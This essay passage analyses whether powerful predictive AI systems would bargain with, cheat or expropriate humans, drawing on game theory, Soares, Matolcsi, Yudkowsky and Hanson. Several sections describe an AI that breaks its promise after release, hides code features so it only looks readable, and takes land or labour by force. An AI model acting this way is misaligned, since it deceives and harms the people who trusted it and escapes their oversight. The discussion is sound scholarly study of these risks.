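In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) studied a simulator that learns only the probabilities of the other player's choices. In pure conflict, this limit protects the simulated player. If she picks her number from 1 to 10 by an unpredictable random process, the simulator learns only that each number is equally likely, and again loses 80 cents a game.

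Where trust is the problem, the same protection can destroy the deal. In the sequel's version of the trust game, Bob asks Alice to lend him $100,000 and sends a robot to act for him. An honest robot earns them $20,000 each, and a dishonest one steals the $100,000. Alice can pay $2,000 to examine the robot. If it is honest with probability $q$, lending is worth

$$20q - 100(1-q)$$

thousand dollars to her, which is above zero for any $q$ over five sixths, or about 83%.

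Bob has no reason to send a perfectly honest robot, because Alice would also lend to one that was honest 99% of the time. He can keep lowering its honesty until it steals with probability 1/6, at which point lending earns Alice nothing on average and earns Bob about $33,000. At 85% honesty, her profit would cover the $2,000 cost of the examination, but Bob won't stop there, because she will already have spent that money when she decides whether to lend. Alice foresees this, so she doesn't pay for the examination and leaves without lending, and the gain from simulation is lost.

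Kovařík and colleagues extended this result to all games in which the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting. If she also never chooses a reply when another would be better for both players, then learning her probabilities adds no equilibrium that both prefer to the old ones. Parfit's traveller is in this position because he decides whether to pay after the driver has taken him home. The driver spends $20 in the hope of receiving $100, so he would break even if the traveller paid one time in five. A traveller with a suitable random device could therefore lower his chance of paying to 20%, and the driver would gain nothing from learning that probability.

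A driver could refuse to carry anyone who isn't certain to pay. The theorem rules this out, because a driver who simulates the passenger and makes the best reply will carry a man who pays 30% of the time. To refuse him, the driver would have to commit to a policy of refusal, with all the difficulties that involves.

The sequel also describes games in which knowing the probabilities is enough. In one, Alice can trust Bob partially by keeping the money in a safer place, where an honest robot earns each of them $10,000 and a dishonest one can steal only $25,000. To make her choose full trust over partial trust, Bob now has to send a robot that is honest about 88% of the time, which leaves her an average profit of nearly $6,000. In equilibrium, Bob usually sends this robot, but 8% of the time he sends one that always steals. Alice examines the robot about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts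 it partially. After the cost of the examinations, she gains about $3,400 on average and he gains about $17,200.

A person dealing with Aruna could do something similar by lending her a van for a week before lending her a house. When there is a moderately safe option like this, she loses out by being only just honest enough.

The gain can also return when two parties must both trust each other and agree on a project, but each prefers a different one. And it returns in some games that depend on privacy. For example, if the business partner generates her password at random, a simulator that learns only probabilities can't steal her money, but may still learn enough about her to trust her. In that case, both sides do better with the weaker form of prediction.

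### The promise that Aruna can't check

So far, the side that had to trust the other could also model it. But when Aruna has to trust a modeller, she can't check its promises the way it can check hers. Say she agrees to sell her house for £60,000, hands over the keys now and waits a year for the money. The house is worth £70,000 to the modeller, so it gains £10,000 if it pays and £70,000 if it doesn't.

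Nate Soares discusses a much larger promise of this kind in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022). An AI that wants only paperclips is locked in a box, and a human offers to release it if it will later give half the universe to humanity. Soares argues that people misunderstand decision theories that recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem when they expect an AI that follows one to keep this bargain. Such an agent leaves the $1,000 because what the predictor puts in the closed box depends on whether the agent would leave it. If someone had filled the closed box without trying to predict anything, the same agent would take both boxes.

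After its release, the AI can look back and ask whether the human would have kept it locked up if it had planned to cheat. Soares imagines a human who inspects the code without fully understanding it, puts the chance of honesty at 50%, and reasons that an expected quarter of the universe is better than anything the next AI is likely to offer. That human would also have released an AI that planned to cheat but looked the same. So planning to cheat would not have made release less likely, and cheating doubles the number of paperclips.

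The argument can be put as a condition on Aruna's judgement. Let $a$ be the probability that she would hand over the keys to a modeller that will pay, and $b$ the probability that she would hand them to one that won't. Being a modeller that pays is the better policy only if

$$10{,}000a > 70{,}000b,$$

which means that she must be more than seven times as likely to trust an honest modeller as a dishonest one. If she would trust an honest one 90% of the time, a cheat must fool her less than 13% of the time. If she can't tell them apart at all, $a$ equals $b$ and honesty never pays.

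If the AI has promised half the universe, keeping the promise benefits it only if she is more than twice as likely to trust an honest AI as a dishonest one. The condition is easier to meet for a smaller share, as in Newcomb's problem. A commenter on the post accepted Soares's argument about large shares but objected that it doesn't rule out very small ones, between a millionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. If the AI has promised a millionth, it does better by being honest as long as humans would be more than a millionth less likely to release a cheat.

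Soares answers that a superintelligence could become confident that even this tiny dependence was missing. It could study the humans closely, perhaps with brain scans, and confirm that they had never looked at the part of its code that mattered. The modeller's knowledge therefore harms Aruna here in a way it doesn't when they haggle over price. A human swindler might keep his word because he isn't sure how much his victim suspected, but the modeller knows how much Aruna suspected.

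### Rewards from a simulator

The argument assumes that nobody else's choices depend on whether the AI keeps its word. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) proposes a way to make them depend on it. If humanity ever builds a superintelligent AI that shares its goals, and spreads through much of the universe, humanity could use a little of its wealth to simulate societies that are about to lose control of an AI. Each simulated AI takes over its world while the simulators watch. If it permanently changes itself so that it will never harm the humans on Earth, the simulators give it ten real planets. If it harms them, it gets at most a computer to run on.

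An AI that had taken over the real Earth would have to wonder whether it was in one of these simulations. Sparing Earth costs it one planet if it isn't and earns it ten if it is. If it thinks that it is in such a simulation with probability $s$, it does better to spare Earth when

$$10s > 1 - s,$$

or when $s$ is more than one eleventh. Hotels face a milder version of this choice when a guidebook sends inspectors who look like ordinary guests. The guests can't check the kitchen, but they benefit because somebody can. Under Matolcsi's plan, the simulators take over the inspection that the humans who released the AI couldn't carry out.

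The inspectors only help if the AI can guess what they want. Soares sees no particular reason why simulators would reward kindness to humans rather than, say, filling the world with corkscrews. Matolcsi thinks that descendants of a civilisation like ours are the most obvious candidates to simulate this moment in its history, and that they would probably care about the humans in it. A commenter objected that an AI that defeated humanity could also run simulations, and reward AIs that ignored human wishes. Matolcsi replied that the reward would take the most resources. People might give up several planets to save Earth, whereas an AI that values every planet equally would not give up more than one to get one.

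Soares and Matolcsi also disagree about whether the humans who succeed would have enough resources to trade. Soares argued in the comments that humanity's success or failure might be almost settled in advance. If survival were as unlikely as winning 75 coin tosses in a row, the branches of reality in which humans survive would be such a small share of the total that all their resources couldn't secure a single star for the other branches. Matolcsi doubts that the odds are so bad, and argues that any sufficiently similar civilisation could provide the resources. Soares later withdrew a different objection, that simulators couldn't produce AIs similar enough to those that real civilisations build, but he still suggested that people should expect oblivion.

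The reward has a more basic weakness. Like the hitchhiker, the successful humans will already be safe when they have to keep the promise and hand over the planets, and commenters pointed out that nobody alive now can bind them. Matolcsi compares his own commitment to a child's solemn promise to spend a hundred-millionth of any future fortune on toys, which he thinks the adult would usually keep. One reply was that people who control a universe might have better uses for even so small a share.

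Matolcsi answers that the AI won't know whether they would pay, but may still find the gamble worthwhile. If it thinks there is an even chance of payment, sparing Earth is better when $s$ is more than one sixth. That threshold is low, but nobody can reliably estimate $s$, and the decision depends on the AI's own estimate. Matolcsi also accepts that the AI might kill a great many people while taking over, because the reward for restraint is small compared with the value of winning. The plan might therefore persuade an AI to leave some humans alive on one planet, but it would do little for people who wanted to make an ordinary bargain with it.

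### Doing without a view of the other mind

In ordinary business, people mostly protect themselves by arranging deals so that they don't need to know whether the other side is honest. For Aruna, the simplest arrangement is for the modeller to pay her £60,000 now and for her to hand over the keys in a year. The modeller can predict whether she will keep her promise, and she doesn't have to judge whether the modeller is honest. Parfit's desert case follows the same order, with the person who can read the other also taking the risk.

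The modeller can't always perform its side of the bargain first. A locked-up AI can't begin by giving away half the universe, because it has nothing to give until the humans release it. And if the modeller has promised never to disturb Aruna in her new home, it can't fulfil that promise in advance.

The two sides can instead carry out the deal at the same time, or in small steps. If Aruna works for the modeller at £200 a day and collects her wages every evening, she never risks more than a day's pay. The modeller has a reason to pay today as long as it needs her tomorrow. It doesn't have that reason on the last day, and if both sides know in advance which day that is, the problem can spread to earlier days. Aruna won't come on a day when she expects no pay, so the day before becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to it. Small steps also fail when an early one makes the modeller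 much stronger. For example, humans who give an AI control of a power station can't count on getting it back if the next payment doesn't arrive.

A modeller that makes many purchases has a reputation to consider. If it gains £10,000 on each honest purchase, it saves £60,000 by not paying Aruna but loses overall if more than six later sellers refuse to deal with it as a result. Soares allows for something like this when he says an agent may keep faith with people who trust everyone if it expects most of those it meets later to judge it by how it treated them. But a modeller can predict who will complain and whom the neighbours will believe, so it could deal honestly with nearly everyone and cheat only the sellers who would be too ashamed to talk. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of a modeller's honesty than of an ordinary buyer's, because an ordinary buyer can't choose victims so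 carefully. Reputation also doesn't restrain an agent that will soon no longer need anyone's trust.

Courts and banks can protect Aruna without knowing the modeller's intentions. If a bank holds £60,000 of the modeller's money and must release it to her after a year, she only needs to understand the bank. A court that can seize the house after a missed payment protects her in a similar way. How well these arrangements work depends on how independent the third party is from the modeller. A modeller that can also predict the judge may find a breach that the judge will excuse, and one that can overpower the court has no reason to obey it.

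The remaining possibility is to build the modeller so that people can check its promises. An honest modeller has a reason to cooperate with these checks, because it loses deals when people can't tell that it is honest. In the trust game, Bobble gives Alice part of its AI's source code for this reason. Kovařík and colleagues note that a company could supply fake code or change the code afterwards, and that an advanced AI might be able to tell when it is being tested.

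Soares thinks an AI would gain even more from a mind that only looked readable. In one of his examples, the AI hides a feature in code too complicated for humans to follow. Other superintelligences can see from this feature that the AI will deal honestly with anyone able to find it, so they cooperate with it, and it cheats the humans. He adds that people who understood an AI well enough to rule out such tricks could probably use that knowledge to build one that wanted to treat them well, and would not need to bargain.

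His conclusion is more convincing when the bargain is over half the universe than when it is over a house. Aruna only needs to know that the modeller can't stop one payment, not everything it will ever think. The modeller could put £60,000 under the control of a program a few lines long, which pays her on a fixed date and accepts no further instructions. Her solicitor could read the program in an afternoon. They would also have to make sure that the modeller couldn't tamper with the machine running the program.

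## Whether a model can replace the person

Every deal so far has depended on the modeller wanting something that only Aruna could give it. If a model of her could supply the same thing, the modeller would not need her agreement, and premise 2 would be true however well she bargained.

### Five things a person can bring to a deal

Aruna could contribute knowledge, labour, property, restraint or permission, and knowledge is the easiest of these for a model to supply. She knows which window sticks and which neighbour complains about noise. An emulation of her brain would contain this knowledge too, while a behavioural model would contain only what her records reveal. The emulation's knowledge ends on the day of the scan, so if a crack appears in the kitchen wall next week, only Aruna will see it. The modeller also has to extract the knowledge, and an emulation that remembers a friend's secret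 will be as unwilling to tell it as she is.

A substitute for her labour doesn't have to resemble her. If she translates contracts, a modeller that wants one translated can use translation software that contains no information about her. A behavioural model that predicts her perfectly may not help, because knowing that she would charge £300 for a translation doesn't produce the translation. An emulation of her could translate the contract and do anything else she does at a desk.

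An agent with a model of Aruna may learn where she keeps her house keys and what price she would accept for the house, but the model doesn't give it the house. The house stays hers until she sells it or somebody seizes it.

People can also earn money by refraining from something. If Aruna were a tenant and evicting her through the courts would cost £3,000, her leaving quietly would be worth up to £3,000 to the landlord. Even someone with no skills or possessions can offer this. A model of her brain might predict that she would fight the eviction, but the landlord would still need Aruna herself to leave without fighting it.

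Permission turns what would be a burglary into a visit. It has to come from whoever holds the right, so a better copy of her brain doesn't provide it. (Whether a forecast that she would agree could ever count as agreement is a question about consent.)

A model can replace a person who contributes only knowledge or labour. An agent that wants her house, or wants her to refrain from something, has to bargain with her, use force or go without. It can't get her permission by force.

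### Why nobody hires ants

Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because they have no common language, and lists many jobs that ants could do, such as clearing the inside of pipes, carrying glue into cracks or checking walls for smoke. People couldn't get this work by force, because the most they can do is kill the ants and take their dirt and a few crumbs. But they could buy it cheaply, since a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar.

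Ants lack a language, and they may also lack the concepts needed to bargain and the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes earlier. But a simple deal would require very little communication. If ants could understand that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen at once, both sides would gain.

An AI could talk to humans, but that doesn't guarantee it would bargain with them. A dog understands commands and rewards, and may get a biscuit for obeying, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it breeds. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved, and used that ability to give orders. Even a bargain might not last. If ants that had been given a plate of honey came back every week and demanded another, the householder would probably regard this as extortion and poison them.

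An employer also has to explain the job, check the work and correct mistakes, and may do better to build a machine to do the job instead. Grace suggests that people might keep some niche uses for a while, because AI systems may become powerful before they can do everything humans do. A good model of a person would make her easier to employ, because the modeller could avoid giving her instructions she would misunderstand or tasks she would do badly.

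### When a person's keep is worth more than her work

David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Economists use it to answer the worry that a more capable agent would have no use for a less capable one. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries.

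| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. But in the time each takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns for each hot dog it makes, and both countries benefit from trading at any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog.

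Suppose Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, and swaps 30 of the buns for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, each country gets the same food as before, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

The example assumes that the Sylvanians will go on living in Sylvania whether or not they trade. Yudkowsky argues that without this assumption, the principle doesn't protect the weaker side. Horses were still relatively good at some jobs after the car arrived, but it wasn't always profitable to feed them.

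Suppose that Aruna lives off a small field, and that her work is worth 4 a day to the modeller. If the modeller covered the field with solar panels, it would get 10 a day. The most it could gain by leaving her there is 4, even if she worked for nothing, so it does better to take the field. More generally, let $v$ be the value of her work, $w$ her wage, $r$ what her resources would yield in the modeller's hands and $f$ the cost of taking them from her. A modeller that considers only its own gain will trade with her if

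$$v - w > r - f.$$

With $v = 4$, $w = 1$ and $r = 10$, it trades only if its losses from taking the field, $f$, would exceed 7. These include what it would lose in fighting her and anyone who helps her, as well as the trust of others, so her safety depends much more on $f$ than on how good she is at her job.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) traces the problem to an assumption about ownership. In Ricardo's example, England and Portugal exchange cloth and wine, and each trades only if that makes it better off than it would be alone. This assumes that each country is free to refuse, which horses never were. In the essay's counterexample, an English dictator conquers Portugal and tells everyone there what to produce. He would still give each country the work it was relatively good at, but the Portuguese might get nothing for it, because their alternative to obeying is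 now death.

Some readers of the essay objected that an AI might find humans useful if it had better things to do with its own time. Another reader replied that when a toddler offers to cook dinner from $77 worth of ingredients, the help may be worth less than nothing, however busy the parent is. Readers also disagreed about horses. One commenter said that the number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959 and has since recovered to about 6.65 million, and suggested that people now keep them because they enjoy riding. If so, the recovery is some comfort, but it depends on people being fond of horses.

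An AI also has little reason to spare a person just because doing so may take few resources. Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so an AI collecting all the sun's light would lose very little by leaving Earth its share. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion. Arnault could want a biscuit and still refuse to pay $77 for it, because he could buy one elsewhere for less. Likewise, a modeller could want the work Aruna does and still refuse to trade for it if a substitute would use fewer resources.

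She could lose her livelihood even if nobody took anything from her. If she rents the field at the market price, the rent will rise to 10 a day while she earns at most 4. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* develops this argument for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human workers in every task. It uses a standard formula for an economy's output,

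$$Y = A L^a K^b W^c, \qquad a + b + c = 1,$$

where $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is labour, $K$ is capital such as factories, and $W$ is land. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. If AGI multiplies both labour and capital by $s$ while the amount of land stays the same, the wage is multiplied by $s^{-c}$. With $c = 0.1$, for example, a thousandfold expansion cuts the wage in half unless technology improves enough to make up for it.

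Epoch AI expects technology to keep wages up for some time, but not forever, because physical limits will eventually slow innovation. It guesses that the chance of wages falling below what a human needs to live is about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. Humans would keep a comparative advantage in something even as their wages fell. But if Aruna owns her field, its rising rent makes her richer, so her outcome depends on whether other agents respect her title to it.

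### An AI that can trade or steal

In the zinc game described earlier, the AI trades only if humans would punish a theft. Thompson then supposes the AI is too strong to punish, and works out when it would still choose not to steal.

In the next version, other AIs control neighbouring territories, and humans can move some of their zinc production there. The local AI can steal everything, which gets it $S$ this year but only $s$ in later years, after people have fled. Or it can skim a smaller amount, $T$, every year, leaving them enough to make them stay. Let $\delta$ be the weight that it gives to next year's income compared with this year's. Skimming is at least as good as stealing if

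$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \ge S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta(S - s) \ge S - T.$$

If stealing brings in 100 at first and 20 a year afterwards, and skimming brings in 60 a year, the AI skims as long as its discount factor $\delta$ is at least one half. The same condition applies when there is only one AI and people have nowhere to flee, because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. A patient AI then taxes them as a sensible autocrat would. Thompson suggests that an AI with no natural lifespan would probably be patient, and that building short-sighted AI systems could therefore backfire.

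These humans survive, but the AI doesn't bargain with them. Thompson assumes that the AI gets more from skimming or taxing than from paying, so it doesn't trade in either case. It might promise to keep taxes low so that people would work harder, but it would choose the rate itself.

Trade returns when the AI has only one chance to deal with the humans. They move first, by deciding how much zinc to produce. If they produce a lot, the AI steals it. If they produce only enough for themselves, there is little to steal, and an AI that wants more has to pay in advance. It does so if

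$$\beta \ge \frac{I}{E},$$

where $E$ is its gain from trade, $I$ is its gain from ignoring humans and spending its time on something else, and $\beta$ is the weight it gives to zinc that arrives later. If $E$ is 50 and $I$ is 30, for example, $\beta$ has to be at least 0.6. The humans then deliver the zinc, because the AI would otherwise come back and take what little they have.

This is the best argument for bargaining with an overwhelmingly strong agent, but it assumes that people can withhold their work. Thompson elsewhere considers an AI that enslaves humans, and argues that it would leave them enough to stay productive. But in the game that restores trade, the AI can only steal from people, trade with them or ignore them. If it could also force them to work, it might not need to trade with them.

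Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things to happen together: humans can't punish the AI, can't escape from it, and face an AI that is impatient. This leaves out the possibility that something else would use their land better. Suppose that the AI can tax humans for 60 a year, or give up one year's income to replace them with machines that bring in 90 a year from then on. Replacing them is better if

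$$\frac{90\delta}{1-\delta} > \frac{60}{1-\delta},$$

which holds when $\delta$ is more than two thirds. Patience protects people from an AI that would ruin a good source of income, but it endangers them if the AI has a better one in mind. Thompson points out that an AI might leave zinc to humans because its own processing power is worth more on harder problems. That is a reason not to mine the zinc itself, but it could still leave the job to simple machines.

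### Prediction and force

None of these results required the AI to know what a particular person was thinking. Varying prediction and force separately helps show how much depends on each.

| | Cannot take by force | Can take by force |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicts badly** | Mohan haggles over Aruna's house | A press gang seizes a sailor it has never met |
| **Predicts well** | Negotiators read the other side's secret instructions | A beekeeper takes honey from a hive |

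In 1921 the United States was negotiating limits on battleships with other naval powers, and Japan wanted to keep seven tons for every ten that the Americans had. American codebreakers read a telegram allowing the Japanese delegates to settle for six if necessary, an episode that their leader, Herbert Yardley, described in *The American Black Chamber* (1931). The Americans held out for six and got it. They still had to negotiate, and in the final treaty they agreed not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam.

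The press gangs that seized men for the British navy had no such knowledge of the sailors they took, and didn't need it. In these four cases, whether anyone bargains depends on who can use force, and how well one side can predict the other makes no difference. Like the American negotiators, a modeller that can predict Aruna but can't overpower her may get a better price, but it still needs an agreement.

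Force works best for taking things that already exist and that the stronger side can find, such as a house or a barrel of honey. It works less well for getting careful labour, because a frightened person can hide a mistake or pretend that a task is impossible. The British navy paid a bounty to volunteers even though it could force men to serve.

Prediction can make force much more effective, as it does for the beekeeper, who knows that smoke will calm the bees. Suppose that in the zinc game an AI gains 100 from a theft that goes unpunished, loses 60 from one that is punished and gains 40 from trade. It faces many separate communities, and a share $r$ of them would fight back. If it can't tell which, it steals from all of them when

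$$100(1-r) - 60r > 40,$$

or when fewer than 37.5% would fight. The table compares it with a modeller that knows how each community would respond.

| Share that would fight | AI that can't tell | Modeller |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Trades with everyone and gains 40 on average | Robs half, trades with half and gains 70 |
| 25% | Robs everyone and gains 60 on average | Robs three quarters, trades with one quarter and gains 85 |

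If half the communities would fight, their reputation protects the rest from an AI that can't tell which ones would fight, but not from one that can model each community. If only a quarter would fight, both AIs rob the rest, but the modelling AI offers the fighters a deal, which avoids a battle that would hurt both sides.

A modeller can also reduce resistance before it begins. A ruler who knows which ten people would organise a revolt can arrest those ten instead of putting soldiers on every street. In the example of Aruna's field, preventing resistance lowers $f$, the cost of taking the field. If $f$ falls from 8 to 6, the modeller stops trading with her and takes it. So force removes the need to bargain, but prediction can give an agent enough force to do this.

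### Putting an emulation to work

An agent that wants only Aruna's labour may not need to overpower her, because it could run an emulation of her on its own computers. *If Uploads Come First*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1994), considers what would happen if people learned to copy brains before they learned to build human-level AI. It is still the most developed picture of an economy in which copies replace people, though emulation now looks less likely to come first, because AI systems that don't copy a brain have advanced much further.

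Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a future in which an employer trains one emulated human brain, or em, to do a job and then copies it a million times. Once ems are cheap, they displace humans in most jobs, and the economy may double in size every few weeks. Ordinary humans can no longer earn a living by working, but those who have invested in the new economy can live on the income.

Critics disagree about how bad this would be for humans. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib (2016), thought humans would have a great life and ems would dominate them no more than workers dominate shareholders. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* objects that such clever ems would find a way to take the humans' income, leaving the humans dependent on charity. Shareholders can live without working only if somebody enforces their claims, and in Hanson's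 economy ems would do nearly all the work, presumably including that of the police and the courts.

An emulation of Aruna can translate contracts because it works as her brain does, so it also has her motives. It wants her friends, her garden and her Sundays off, and it wonders why it should translate anything. To get it to work, the employer has to pay, persuade, coerce or alter it.

Paying an emulation might be cheap. Suppose it costs £1 an hour to run and will work for £1.50 an hour, and its first hours of work are worth £30 each. Employers gain by making more copies as long as an extra hour of work is worth more than £1.50. As they add copies, both the value of an extra hour and the wage fall towards £1.50. Hanson told Gizmodo that wages would fall close to what an emulation needs to keep running, and that employers would try to evade minimum wage laws by using hidden copies. Aruna's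 copies might all refuse to work for so little, since each knows that the others think as it does, but an employer could then copy somebody else.

Persuasion would be easier with an emulation than with the original. The employer can start a copy from the same saved state each time, try a different request and keep the one that works. The copy has no memory of the earlier attempts, so it can't learn to distrust the employer or hold out for the better offer it refused yesterday. The employer is still bargaining, but with someone who always begins again from the beginning. (What the employer may owe to the discarded copies depends on their moral status.)

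In exchanges that Hanson quotes in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan asked why owners wouldn't motivate ems with hunger, exhaustion or pain. In a separate post for Econlib (2016), he gave an economic reason to expect slavery. He argued that, apart from law and morality, an employer's only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that it doesn't know how much they can do, so a slave can hide her ability and work slowly. But the owner of an em can make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to do their best, and then demand as much from every other copy. In the terms used for Aruna's house sale, the em loses its information rent. In this case, better prediction makes force useful for skilled labour, where it would otherwise work poorly.

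Hanson replied that slavery brings little profit when wages are already close to subsistence. At an hourly wage of £1.50 and a running cost of £1, enslaving the emulation would save its employer 50p an hour, less the cost of making it obey. His argument is weaker for the first few emulations, because their scarcity would let them demand a good wage. If their work is worth £30 an hour, an owner who didn't pay them would save up to £29 an hour.

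In *The Future of Slavery*, his review of the historical literature, Hanson separates control over a person's pain, actions and income, which different owners can hold. An em might choose its own work but owe part of its earnings to whoever paid for the scan. Hanson wrote in *Caplan Debate Status* that he still saw no reason why all ems would be full slaves. The historical evidence may not settle the matter, since Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, considers some of the review's claims wrong and others open to dispute.

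Caplan also expected employers to avoid the problem by copying humble workaholics with little private life, who would serve without complaint. He told Hanson that if employers did this and treated the copies as slaves, at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong. An employer that selects workers this way has replaced Aruna with somebody easier to manage, so it has no use for a model of her, but it still can't get her house.

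If the employer wants Aruna's skills without her reluctance, it has to alter the emulation. That would take a detailed understanding of the brain, because her skill with contracts may depend on the same pride and stubbornness that make her refuse to work on Sundays. If the alteration succeeded, the employer would have an excellent and contented translator, but it would still need an unaltered copy to find out how Aruna herself would respond to an offer.

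## Predicted consent and forced uploading

Suppose the modeller is certain that Aruna would sell her house for £52,000 if it asked her. While she is out, it pays £52,000 into her bank account, moves her furniture to the flat she was hoping to rent and changes the locks. Most people would still think that the modeller had taken her house, even though it had paid the price she would have agreed to.

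By saying yes, Aruna would have given the modeller both evidence of what she wanted and permission to act on it. Just as a perfect opinion poll doesn't elect a president, an accurate forecast of her answer doesn't obviously give the modeller permission, though it can supply the evidence.

The forecast may also be less favourable than it looks. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, mentions Japa Pallikkathayil's case of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without asking. If Aruna is like this, she would accept £52,000 on the telephone but be furious to come home to new locks. A modeller with her full response function knows both reactions, so it can't cite only the first.

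Sometimes predicting that a person would consent does seem to be enough to justify acting. If a passenger is asleep when her train reaches the last stop, a stranger may touch her arm to wake her. She would surely agree, the touch is trivial, and nobody can ask her without waking her. The modeller, by contrast, took something as significant as a house and could have telephoned first to ask.

### Whether a hypothetical yes counts

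The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known objection to hypothetical agreement in *The Original Position*, a 1970s essay. John Rawls had argued that principles are just if people would agree to them without knowing their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract at all, even a weak one. In one of his examples, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A court could not fairly force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

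The painting example is a weaker objection to a modeller than to Rawls. The man's answer on Monday depended on ignorance that he has since lost, but the modeller predicts what Aruna would say this morning, given everything she now knows. The modeller has only failed to ask her, so if it still does wrong by acting on its prediction, asking must matter in itself.

One explanation is that consent is a power, and a power has no effect until its holder uses it. A landlord entitled to end a lease hasn't ended it until he gives notice, even if everyone knows he will. Enoch compares hypothetical consent on this view to hypothetical water, which does nothing for a thirsty person.

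Another objection is that hypothetical consent doesn't help justify an act, even when it seems to. Suppose doctors may give an unconscious patient blood because she would have agreed, and she would have agreed because she wants to live. Then her wish to live justifies the transfusion without any appeal to what she would have agreed to.

Enoch answers this objection with a comparison from chemistry. Several molecular structures can make a substance soluble in water. If any of them would have had the same effect on a living cell, solubility explains the effect better than the particular structure does. Similarly, the patient might have agreed out of fear of death, obedience to doctors or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If doctors may treat her whatever her reason, what matters is that she would have agreed.

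That leaves room for hypothetical consent to count but doesn't show when it does. To decide, Enoch asks why actual consent matters in a given case and whether hypothetical consent would serve the same purpose. He imagines two unconscious patients who need blood and would refuse it if awake. One is a Christian Scientist who rejects transfusions on religious grounds, and the other is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the frightened patient, but is troubled by treating the Christian Scientist. Her refusal is part of who she takes herself to be, while the frightened patient may wish he didn't have his fear.

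Enoch concludes that consent protects two interests. Non-alienation is a person's interest in living by her own deep commitments, and sovereignty is her interest in having the final say over what is hers to decide. When Enoch asks for the salt and his daughter withholds it for the sake of his health, she threatens none of his deep commitments, but she takes away a decision that is his to make. Facts about what someone would have chosen can show whether an action fits her commitments, but she hasn't had the final say if someone else has already acted.

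On this account, the modeller that changed Aruna's locks may have violated her sovereignty without acting against her commitments. Enoch allows that hypothetical consent can make an act less wrong without making it permissible, so changing the locks was less wrong than it would have been if she had wanted to die in that house.

Enoch leaves open whether sovereignty matters for its own sake. A defender of the modeller could argue that it matters only because people who have the final say usually end up with lives that fit their commitments. If so, a modeller that never misjudged people's commitments would have much less reason to ask for their consent. Enoch's political example suggests otherwise, since a dictatorship that governed in line with everybody's deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship. The example is persuasive, though people may react to it partly because actual dictators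 misjudge their subjects badly.

Even if sovereignty matters only as a safeguard, the modeller has a practical reason to ask for Aruna's consent. Her neighbours and a court can check her signature, but they could not distinguish the modeller's claim to have known she would agree from the same claim made by a burglar.

### Patients who cannot speak

Hospitals have to act on predicted consent when a patient can't consent. According to TUM's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (2025), doctors ideally follow a living will. Without one, relatives or legal representatives work out what the patient would have wanted, and if an emergency leaves no time for that, the doctors do what is best for the patient.

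Relatives deciding for a patient are usually expected to use substituted judgement, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question, what the patient would have chosen in these circumstances had she been able to, and the moral claim that others should act on the answer. A better predictor can only help with the factual question.

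*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops and whose brain is badly damaged. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the tube. Earp and colleagues report that relatives' guesses about a patient's wishes are only slightly better than chance when it isn't medically clear which treatment is best. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, which covered a wider range of scenarios, found that relatives guessed correctly 68% of the time.

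In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical aid called the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, values and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in various medical situations. A model would then find how the answers vary with characteristics such as age, education and religion, and use an unconscious patient's characteristics to estimate the probability that she would want a particular treatment. For example, if most young women from her background would refuse long-term tube feeding, the model would predict that she would refuse it too.

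Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version called the P4. Its builders would take a large language model and train it further on text by or about one patient, such as her emails, blog posts and medical records. She could also answer questionnaires in advance, or make a series of choices designed to reveal what she values. The builders could give medical material more weight by training the model on it more times. The P4 would estimate which treatment she would want, how strongly she would want it and how much say she would want her family to have. It might predict that S would want the feeding tube even though most women like her would not.

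Nobody had finished and tested a P4 of this design by April 2026, but simpler predictors exist. For *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Georg Starke and colleagues trained three models on survey data from 1,811 Swiss adults. One used demographic facts, another used the kind of data found in medical records, and the third added richer information about individual preferences. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best average accuracy in that study was 70.6%.

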